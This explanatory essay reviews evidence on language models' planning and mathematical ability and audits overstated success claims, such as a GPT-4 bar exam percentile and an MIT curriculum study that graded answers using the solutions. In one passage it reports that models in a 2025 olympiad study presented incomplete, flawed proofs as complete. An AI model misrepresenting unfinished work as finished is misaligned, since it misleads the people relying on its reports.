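Corrêa and colleagues did not recommend replacing planners with language models. LAMA used one processor core and 8 gigabytes of memory, while DeepSeek-R1, the only model whose requirements they could estimate, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes on specialised chips. Running GPT-5 on the problems cost about $100. The experiment accepted any valid plan, so it did not test optimal planning, where the solver must find the shortest or cheapest plan. Optimal planning matters when each step uses fuel or working time.

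### A benchmark that seems to disagree

A reader could cite another recent paper against these results. In *ACPBench Hard*, Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) report that all but a few of the language models they tested scored below 65%. They revised the paper in February 2026 and presented it that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, so it looks about as current as the work of Corrêa and colleagues.

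*ACPBench Hard* first appeared in March 2025, months before GPT-5, and was published at a conference a year later, so the models it tested are older than the publication date suggests. Papernotes' summary of the paper, also titled *ACPBench Hard*, counts 15 models and names o1-preview, the early version of o1 from September 2024, as the strongest. On half of the tasks, o1-preview's accuracy was no higher than 66%.

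ACPBench Hard also uses different tasks. Its 1,040 questions test the separate judgements that planning involves, rather than requiring a complete plan. A model may have to list every action that is currently possible, name a fact that must become true on the way to the goal, or find the first step that goes wrong in a plan. Almost all the models failed at listing the possible actions. A conventional planner has to list them at every step of its search, but a person can stack blocks correctly without listing every available move, and a language model might be able to as well.

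*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (July 2026) had models answer the same questions directly, after reasoning, and inside a program that let them keep written notes on the states they had explored. It concluded that the questions measure two distinct planning abilities. If so, a single percentage for "planning" is misleading, whether it is high or low.

The most recent results come from a test in Bangla, where a model must find a plan that satisfies a set of constraints or say that none exists. *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), published in October, reports these scores:

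| Model or setting | Exactly correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning | 80.3% |
| Best result without reasoning | 30.9% |

Seven of the settings without reasoning did worse than a program that answers "infeasible" every time. In an audit of wrong plans from two models, those from the small Qwen3.5-2B mostly violated hard constraints, while those from GPT-6.1 Sol more often differed in how they broke ties. The percentages are not comparable with PlanBench's because the problems differ from Blocksworld, but the gap between models that reason in writing and models that answer at once is at least as wide as in 2024.

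### Was "LLMs can't plan" refuted?

The claim that language models can't plan was largely right about GPT-3 and GPT-4, and still is. Nobody has found a prompt that makes GPT-4 good at Mystery Blocksworld, and GPT-3.5's score of zero on the 360 new problems agrees with what Valmeekam and colleagues reported in 2023. But "can't" was too strong for GPT-4, which solved a third of the plain problems, unless it had retrieved all those solutions. The argument that it had was based on how sharply its performance fell when the problems used new names. That drop is good evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiar words, but weaker evidence that it did nothing else.

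The claim that language models cannot plan is false as a general statement. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, which take in text and generate one token at a time, find valid plans for new problems far larger than those GPT-4 failed to solve. Gemini 3.1 Pro also passes the test that Kambhampati's group chose to distinguish planning from retrieval, with only a small drop in performance.

The claim that language models cannot plan may still hold for models that answer without long written reasoning. GPT-4.1 solved only 20 of 360 problems, and the low scores in *BANGLAPLAN* also suggest that such models are still poor planners. This agrees with the theoretical limits on what a transformer can compute in a single pass. But this narrower claim covers only one way of training and using language models, whereas the 2024 essay had found nothing in their training or use to suggest that they could do any principled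 reasoning. Reinforcement learning changed how the models were trained, and longer answers changed how they were used.

Kambhampati's practical advice has lasted better than his diagnosis. Conventional planners such as LAMA return only valid plans, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems. Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to identify those failures, as Kambhampati had recommended.

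## Can language models produce new mathematics?

Critics who call language models stochastic parrots or approximate retrievers usually mean that the models can only recombine what they have read. Mathematics is a good test of this claim because a model can't have read the proof of a problem that nobody has solved, and mathematicians or a proof-checking program can establish whether the model's proof is right. Novelty is harder to judge in biology, where scientists dispute whether a CRISPR-like system that Anthropic announced was a new discovery. Until late 2025, much of the evidence from mathematics supported the critics' view.

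### School problems with new names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) came from a team at Apple, several of whom later worked on the study of puzzles and "accuracy collapse". It tested whether models could solve school word problems or had memorised them. The team turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular test, into templates with changeable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each.

Most models did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers then added clauses that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

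| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.2% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 95.1% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 94.9% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

The worst-affected model, a small one, lost about 65 percentage points. The researchers suggested that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

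The middle columns of the table barely support this for the best models, which lost 0.3 to 2.2 points when the names and numbers changed. The irrelevant clauses did expose a real weakness. But pupils also learn to expect every number in a school problem to matter, so without a comparison with people it is hard to say how much of the drop reflects an inability to reason.

### From under 5% to a gold medal

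Many mathematics contests ask only for a final number, which a model can get right through faulty reasoning. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) therefore had experts grade complete proofs. They tested models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the country's best school students, soon after it took place in March, before solutions could enter the training data.

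In the first round, every model scored less than 5% of the 42 available points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released at about the same time, then scored about 25%. The models skipped essential steps by treating them as obvious, or assumed that a pattern in small cases would always hold, and almost always presented the result as a complete proof. Petrov and colleagues fairly concluded that the models they tested had "substantial limitations" in writing rigorous proofs.

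Less than four months later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad's own graders marked Google's proofs, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its own. These were not the systems that had failed in the spring, but Huang and Yang soon reported, in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, that Google's public model could also solve five of the problems if software made it repeatedly check and revise its proofs.

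The medals refuted the claim that language models can't write rigorous proofs, but they didn't show that models could produce new mathematics. Olympiad problem setters already have solutions, and they choose problems that a talented teenager can solve in a few hours.

### Ten problems that people had already solved

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists many of them and marks some as "open". In October 2025, this label led to an embarrassing mistake at OpenAI.

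The episode began with a post joking that GPT-5 had solved Erdős problem 339 by realising that someone else had done so 20 years earlier, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The mathematician Mark Sellke followed with ten more problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. According to The Decoder, other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

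Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). GPT-5 had found published solutions that he didn't know about. On his site, "open" means only that he is unaware of a paper that solves the problem. Weil deleted the post. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the affair "embarrassing", according to *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (TechCrunch).

In her Bloomberg column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was looking "ever fuzzier". She wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". This was also inaccurate. GPT-5 had found references, as the first post had said, and it was Weil who presented the solutions as GPT-5's own.

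The mistake showed that a senior executive had announced a result without checking it. It was poor evidence about whether GPT-5 could prove anything new, because a model can find a paper whether or not it has that ability.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gave better evidence in a September 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes. GPT-5 had helped him with a step in a proof after several wrong attempts, which he corrected as he would a graduate student's. He thought that "right now" AI "almost certainly" couldn't write a whole research paper correctly and well, but that judgement went out of date within a year.

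### More pairs than Erdős expected

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures (OpenAI, 2026). The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can form five such pairs if they are the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that for large n this maximum grows only slightly faster than n. The model found a way to get more pairs than he thought possible.

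This problem really was open, and mathematicians cared about it. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that no earlier AI proof had "come close" to the standard of a top journal. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* also quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who called it the only interesting result AI had produced autonomously so far.

The proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, according to Quanta Magazine, and human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), which introduces a collection of unsolved problems for testing AI, called such results an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics.

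### How the Jacobian counterexample works

The next famous conjecture to be disproved was the Jacobian conjecture. On 20 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that is short enough to examine. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the answer.

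The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which send each point in a space to another point using formulas built only from addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches the space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, every point has a small region around it in which no two points land in the same place. The conjecture was that a polynomial map with this property never sends any two points, however far apart, to the same place.

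Fable's map has three coordinates and a determinant of −2 everywhere. Yet it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0):

(0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

The third of the map's three formulas, for instance, is 2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃. At the second point it equals 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, as it should.

Checking the example is easy, but *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) explains why brute force was unlikely to find it. The map's formulas have degree seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have degree 18. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients must all be zero. (Tao's post gives 1,299, but the expression beside it comes to 1,329.) The map has only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 for each of its three polynomials in three variables.

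Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, then describes a geometric explanation that people worked out afterwards. It starts with multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q to get a cubic. Most cubics arise in three ways:

| L | Q | L × Q |
|---|---|---|
| x − 1 | x² − 5x + 6 | x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 |
| x − 2 | x² − 4x + 3 | x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 |
| x − 3 | x² − 3x + 2 | x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 |

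The cubic alone doesn't determine which pair produced it, so multiplication is not invertible. But suppose we know L was x − 1, and a small change moves the cubic's roots from 1, 2 and 3 to 1.01, 2 and 3. The new L must have the root 1.01, because the other roots are too far away. So two different pairs that are close together never give the same cubic, as long as L and Q have no root in common.

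Doubling L and halving Q leaves their product unchanged. To remove this remaining ambiguity, the construction requires a quantity called the resultant to equal 1. The resultant is zero exactly when L and Q share a root, so this condition also ensures that they don't share one.

Multiplication now has the two properties that a counterexample needs, but the Jacobian conjecture is about maps on ordinary space. Write L as az + bw and Q as cz² + dzw + ew², with a second variable w in place of the constant terms. The pairs with resultant 1 form a curved four-dimensional surface that is not ordinary space in disguise. The construction takes a slice of it by also fixing one coefficient of the cubic at 1:

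a²e − abd + cb² = 1

ad + bc = 1

If a is not zero, these equations determine d and e from a, b and c. If a is zero, they become cb² = 1 and bc = 1, so b and c must both be 1, while d and e can take any value. So each value of a gives a complete plane, and Tao shows by calculation that the planes fit together into ordinary three-dimensional space. Rewriting the multiplication in the coordinates of that space gives Fable's map, up to trivial changes. Tao calls the fit a miracle and doesn't have a completely satisfactory geometric reason for it.

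Factoring cubics is school algebra, and the resultant is a standard tool. But no text contained the fact that multiplication, restricted to this slice, disproves the conjecture. The explanation came after the formulas, so we can't tell from it how Fable found them.

### Hundreds of results in one day

Aaronson notes in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that an internal OpenAI model solved another ten significant problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science in August. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) published an audit, *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had listed 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. It supplied a complete proof for 42% of the problems in Lean, a language in which a computer program checks every step.

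OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by then and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics. They estimate that a typical result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, costing very roughly $100 to $1,000, so most did not need an enormous search.

The fully proved results included the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that computers can't efficiently improve on the standard approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper containing the proof horribly written and said it "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the codes she and her colleagues had used. The release also contained a long-sought partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly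 the prime numbers are spread.

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's models had proved a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson reported it under the ironic title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the volunteer communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library verified the proof.

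Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026) describes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The statement compares two quantities that are computed from a square table of numbers. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d they are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

Fast methods exist for computing the determinant of a large table. The proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent as quickly. Researchers had been trying to prove this since the late 1970s.

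On 24 November OpenAI settled how quickly computers can multiply two n × n matrices. The number of steps grows roughly as n^ω. With the school method ω is 3, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. Volker Strassen reduced that factor to seven in the 1960s, and many experts expected it could go as low as four (ω = 2). OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4, which makes the factor about 4.8. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson says he was most shocked by a proof that ω is greater than 2, which he had thought might be almost as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the central open problem of computer science.

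By then he was pleading with readers not to deny what was happening. He complained that some people used trivial details, such as unused sections of a Lean file, to declare the proofs false. When he wrote about the Riemann proof, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, though several results without a certificate had failed.

### Counterexamples and familiar techniques

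Schneier (2026) took a more careful sceptical position in an August essay, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*. He accepted that the results were amazing, but thought they were generally either counterexamples or new applications of known techniques that experts had missed.

Language models don't seem to depend on counterexamples more than people do. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, or 21%. A wider survey, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results from the past decade.

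The same survey found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems had been resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The most resolved in any earlier year was four. djbinder attributes the recent wave to AI and to people with heavy AI assistance, so the total doesn't measure what models did alone.

Schneier's second group fits the evidence better. The October paper on the Riemann hypothesis presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP end with diagonalisation, which Aaronson calls the oldest trick in the book, though a highly nontrivial compression step comes first. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Roman Sauer said he recognised one of his own tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He called those solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned.

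Sauer also repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If using an old technique in an unexpected place counts as recombination, then much human mathematics is recombination too, and the claim that models "only recombine" implies no limit on what they can prove. If the claim means that models can't get beyond the results in their training data, the 2026 proofs refute it. Moshkovitz, an expert on the subject, did not recognise the code in the Unique Games proof, which counts against even Schneier's milder description.

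Another objection is that the labs may have reported only the problems that suited AI. Henry Wilton, also in Proofs and Prompts, criticised OpenAI for not disclosing how it chose problems or how often it failed. Leech and colleagues estimate that the model attempted about 4,000 problems. If so, it fully solved only around 6% of them, though that is a remarkably high rate for major open problems.

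The Riemann hypothesis is harder to explain by selection, because it was not an obscure target that Anthropic could have picked after the fact. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, considers it the problem that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

### Choosing questions and building theories

In nearly all these cases, people supplied the question. Nicholas Williams, another mathematician in the Proofs and Prompts collection, points out that mathematicians also have to decide "what the good conjectures should be in the first place". In September, Tao wrote that AI is mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion" and could make them scarce (reproduced in Willison, 2026). He also feared that researchers would stop sharing promising ideas, because even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off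 a massive AI effort to solve it first.

The labs published answers to existing questions and did not ask mathematicians to judge new conjectures, so their results don't show whether a model can pose good problems.

David Bessis argued for theory-building in *The fall of the theorem economy* in April 2026, before any of these famous problems were solved. He says the real innovation in one of his own papers was the language that made its main theorem possible, especially two definitions, rather than the theorem itself. Other researchers later used that language in a 700-page book. The 2026 proofs contain at least some candidates for this kind of innovation. The Unique Games proof needed a new kind of code, and the October paper on the Riemann hypothesis introduced a new sieve, a tool for counting primes. These will prove to be lasting concepts only if someone finds further uses for them.

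That will take time, because people have to understand the proofs first. When Aaronson wrote about the October release, humans still appeared to understand almost none of the proofs, and he expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas from the 17.4 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis. But new mathematics from AI can also be published in a form that people already understand. In November three computer scientists published a faster method for finding the network with the lowest total weight that connects a set of points, another problem that had been open for decades. Aaronson quotes their statement that AI had generated the main ideas entirely. They checked, simplified and clarified the proof before releasing it.

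## Which claims of success did not survive checking?

OpenAI's October 2025 announcement about the Erdős problems was discredited as soon as the keeper of the list objected. Other claims of success lasted longer because checking them required new experiments or regrading hundreds of answers. The main flaws were an unsuitable comparison, faulty grading, test problems that had leaked into training data, and uncertainty about how much people had contributed. Some of these claims later became true of newer systems.

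### Comparison with the wrong texts and raters

In March 2018, Microsoft said its system could translate sentences of Chinese news into English "with the same quality and accuracy as a person" (Microsoft, 2018). The system could only translate, but it used the transformer design that later language models use. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between ratings of machine and human translations.

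Hassan and colleagues had bilingual crowd workers rate, from 0 to 100, how accurately single translated sentences conveyed the Chinese original. Their system averaged 69.0 and a professional translation 68.5. An older human translation of the same sentences got only 62.1, so the result depended on which human translation the system was compared with. The researchers warned that it might not hold for other languages or subjects. Arul Menezes, who helped lead the project, described the conditions as the "best-case situation" for data, according to Microsoft.

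Under this definition, any test too crude to detect a difference will produce parity. Microsoft had collected at least 1,827 ratings per system, so the number of ratings wasn't the problem. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) questioned the choice of texts and raters. Half of the 2,001 Chinese sentences came from English articles that people had translated, and the system was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, which makes it easier for a machine to translate.

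Toral and colleagues asked two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers to rank the translations again, this time with the neighbouring sentences in view. They converted the rankings into scores, where higher is better:

| Original language and raters | Professional translation | Microsoft's system |
|---|---|---|
| English, all raters | 0.77 | 1.06 |
| Chinese, all raters | 1.94 | 1.20 |
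| Chinese, researchers only | 1.32 | 0.94 |
| Chinese, professional translators only | 2.25 | 1.20 |

For text originally written in Chinese, the raters as a whole and the professionals alone significantly preferred the human translation. The differences in the other two rows were not significant.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested whether context affects how professional translators compare machine and human translations. When the translators judged the accuracy of isolated sentences, they preferred the machine translation 49.5% of the time and the human one 41.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. When they judged whole articles, they preferred the machine translation 37% of the time and the human one 52%. In one article, the machine had translated the name of a single app as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat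 Move", an inconsistency that a translator might miss when judging each sentence on its own.

Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, then checked 150 sentences for errors. Counting each type of error at most once per sentence, they found 129 in the human translation and 237 in the machine's. They also ordered a second professional translation, which an editor had polished for fluency. It had 177 errors, mostly because it left things out, and raters did not find it significantly more accurate than the machine's. Only one person classified the errors, and all the texts were news. But organisers of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) saw a similar reversal in English-to-Czech translation. One system beat the human translation in 2018, then lost to human translators in 2019, when raters could see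 the surrounding text and all the source texts were originally written in English.

The 2018 system had not matched professional translators, but later systems have done so under stricter conditions. At WMT in 2025, professional annotators judged translations of difficult texts that were originally in the source language, with the rest of the document available. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that in the WMT contests where experts marked individual errors, the human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024.

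The quality of the human translations still matters, because a machine that beats a rushed translator may not beat a careful one. In the contests that Kim and colleagues examined, experts found errors in 19% to 87% of the human-translated segments, depending on the contest.

Current systems also have weaknesses that ordinary tests seldom reveal. For *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) invited people to submit examples that leading systems get wrong. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record", which Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol translated into Czech with a feminine word for "nurses", although the record is for men. On 911 selected hard examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations met all the requirements about 42% of the time, while the contributors' own translations met them about 99% of the time.

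This gap is weak evidence about ordinary texts, because the organisers accepted an example only if nearly all the systems shown to the contributor failed it and the contributor's translation passed. When other bilingual people rated a sample without seeing the requirements, they gave the human translations 81 out of 100 and Gemini's 77. When the requirements were shown, the scores were 91 and 68. Language models now commonly translate ordinary texts at a professional level in several language pairs, but a careful translator can still catch mistakes that most readers would miss.

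### Comparison with the wrong test-takers

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model scored "around the top 10% of test-takers" on a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers must pass to practise (Tech Brew, 2024). A separate paper by Daniel Martin Katz, Michael Bommarito and colleagues reported a score of 297, above the pass mark of 273 in Arizona, one of the stricter states. The ABA Journal covered the result under the headline *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*.

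Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, examined where the percentile came from. It matched people who took the exam in Illinois in February, many of whom were repeating it because they had failed in July. Repeaters score lower than other candidates. Martínez estimated GPT-4's position in other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | near 90th percentile | – |
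| July candidates | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The score is 297 in every row. Suppose that out of every 100 candidates, 68 score below GPT-4 and 40 (an invented figure) fail. Everyone who failed is among the 68. Removing them leaves 60 candidates, 28 of whom scored below GPT-4, so GPT-4 is at about the 47th percentile (28/60) among those who passed.

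Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but questioned how the original researchers had graded its essays. He thought the fairest comparison was with first-time candidates or, for comparing GPT-4 with actual lawyers, with those who passed (Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*). The original researchers rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

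The evidence that GPT-4 reached a passing score on the bar exam is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it scored in the top 10%. The essay results also matter more than the overall percentile to anyone who wants to use a model for legal work, because lawyers write arguments rather than answer multiple-choice questions.

### Grading with the answers in hand

In June 2023, *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* reported that GPT-3.5 had solved a third of 4,550 questions from MIT courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. It also reported that GPT-4, with prompt engineering, had achieved a "perfect solve rate" on a test set that excluded image-based questions. Several of the paper's 15 authors were MIT professors. The claim spread quickly on social media, where people often said that GPT-4 could complete an MIT degree.

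Three MIT students found what they called "glaring problems" in the data, according to iSchools' *News Feature* (2023), which cites an article in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*. About 4% of the test questions lacked information needed to answer them. A model can't legitimately score 100% on such a test, so these questions alone showed that something was wrong with the grading.

GPT-4 graded its own answers using the official solutions. When it marked an answer wrong, the software tried again with a different kind of prompt. Some of these prompts contained worked examples, and a few of those examples were almost identical to the question and included the solution.

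Retrying until the grader is satisfied would inflate the score even if every grade were right. If a model solves a question with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

probability of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each of five independent answers has a 50% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 97%. A student allowed to submit five answers and keep the one that matched the key would also score much higher than in an ordinary exam. Grading mistakes raise the score further, because the software stopped as soon as GPT-4 marked an answer correct, even if it was wrong.

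The authors withdrew the paper. According to Analytics India Magazine, GPT-4 scored much lower in the students' own tests. The questions remained, along with evidence that GPT-4 could solve some of them. Models that have since proved open conjectures could presumably solve nearly all of the questions that are complete, but the 2023 experiment gave no good reason to believe that GPT-4 could.

### Self-correction: accepted, refuted, then trained

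A similar fault affected a more influential claim, reported by several groups in 2023, that language models improved when they criticised and revised their own answers. *Self-Refine* (Madaan et al., 2023) had a model write an answer, comment on it and rewrite it, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks. *Reflexion* (Shinn et al., 2023) had models write down what had gone wrong in a failed attempt before trying again. The idea was attractive because it promised better answers without further training.

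*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, October 2023) distinguished between self-correction with and without the help of correct answers, which reports of successful self-correction had often mixed. In some experiments, the software used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This kept the model from changing answers that were already right, so revision could only help. A user who doesn't know the correct answer can't use this method.

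When Huang and colleagues used the correct answers to decide when GPT-4 should stop revising, its score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. When GPT-4 had to judge its own answers, the score fell to 91.5% after one round of revision and 89% after two, because it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. Huang and colleagues also found that one of the gains reported in *Self-Refine* came from a weak first prompt, which left out a requirement included in the revision prompt. When they stated the requirement at the start, a single attempt did better than revision.

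Their conclusion covered only reasoning without outside feedback, so a model might still be able to use the result of running a program, or revise the tone of a letter. Kambhampati's laboratory had reached a similar result for plans. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputed even the conclusion about reasoning without feedback. It reported improvements when researchers turned off random sampling and avoided prompts that hint that the first answer is wrong. A prompt such as "find the problems with your answer" does encourage a model to abandon a correct answer.

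The "yet" in Huang's title was justified, because training soon changed the result. Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a Gemini model for improving on its first attempt at mathematics problems. Asking for a second attempt lowered the model's accuracy by about 11 percentage points before this training and raised it by about four afterwards. OpenAI's o1, released the same month as the paper, went back over its steps within a single long answer, and other reasoning models followed.

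In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek said that R1-Zero had learned to re-examine its own reasoning. DeepSeek had trained this version of R1 by reinforcement learning, without first showing it examples of long reasoning. Partway through an algebra problem, the model wrote "Wait", called this an "aha moment" and started to recheck its steps. DeepSeek presented this as a strategy that the model had developed because training rewarded correct answers.

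Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found similar passages in the base model's answers, before any reinforcement learning, so the training seems to have made an existing behaviour more frequent rather than created it. They also found that R1-Zero's answers with such passages were often no more accurate than its other answers to the same question. A sentence that sounds like a discovery is therefore weak evidence that the model has corrected anything. Rechecking may still be useful, because a model may recheck mainly when an attempt is already going badly.

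The dispute over the "aha moment" is about where the behaviour came from and what the words indicate. It doesn't undermine the gains that reasoning models made on mathematics problems, where a program checked the final answers. It also doesn't revive the 2023 claim, which was about prompting models that had no such training. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested how far the weakness persisted by placing the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier text. Models often corrected the user's error and missed their own, and adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of these failures. Many models evidently had some ability to correct themselves but did not use it without a cue.

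### Contamination and broken tests

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of programming ability. Its 500 tasks are real problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. Some tasks in the original collection were impossible, so people checked the tasks before OpenAI released this version in August 2024.

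OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) withdrew the company's support for the test. Models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. This is hard to prevent because the projects and their fixes are public.

The tests were also faulty. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the 500 tasks, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 tasks, so faulty tests could have caused a large share of the remaining failures.

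Contamination inflates models' scores, while tests that reject good solutions lower them. The two errors don't reliably cancel out, so a rise of a few points could come from better programming or better recall. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

A third problem is that maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, may reject solutions that pass the automatic tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review solutions that had passed. They covered three of the 12 projects and 95 of the tasks, and would have rejected many of the solutions. The tests check what a program does in particular cases, but a maintainer also has to be able to read the code and keep it working later.

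OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It later audited the newer test too, and now estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Models have still improved at programming. Anthropic's current models run engineering work for days, which the 2024 models could not do. But the flaws in SWE-bench Verified mean that small differences between high scores on it, which companies had often reported when they released new models, were poor evidence of which model was better.

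### Unclear human contribution

The most recent case is still open. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an unusual pattern in the genetic code of viruses. The company described it as a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the system did.

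Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the team there. The team had shared that work with Claude while using it for research. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN story, reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested.

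Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to a *New York Times* story that *The Irish Times* published as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

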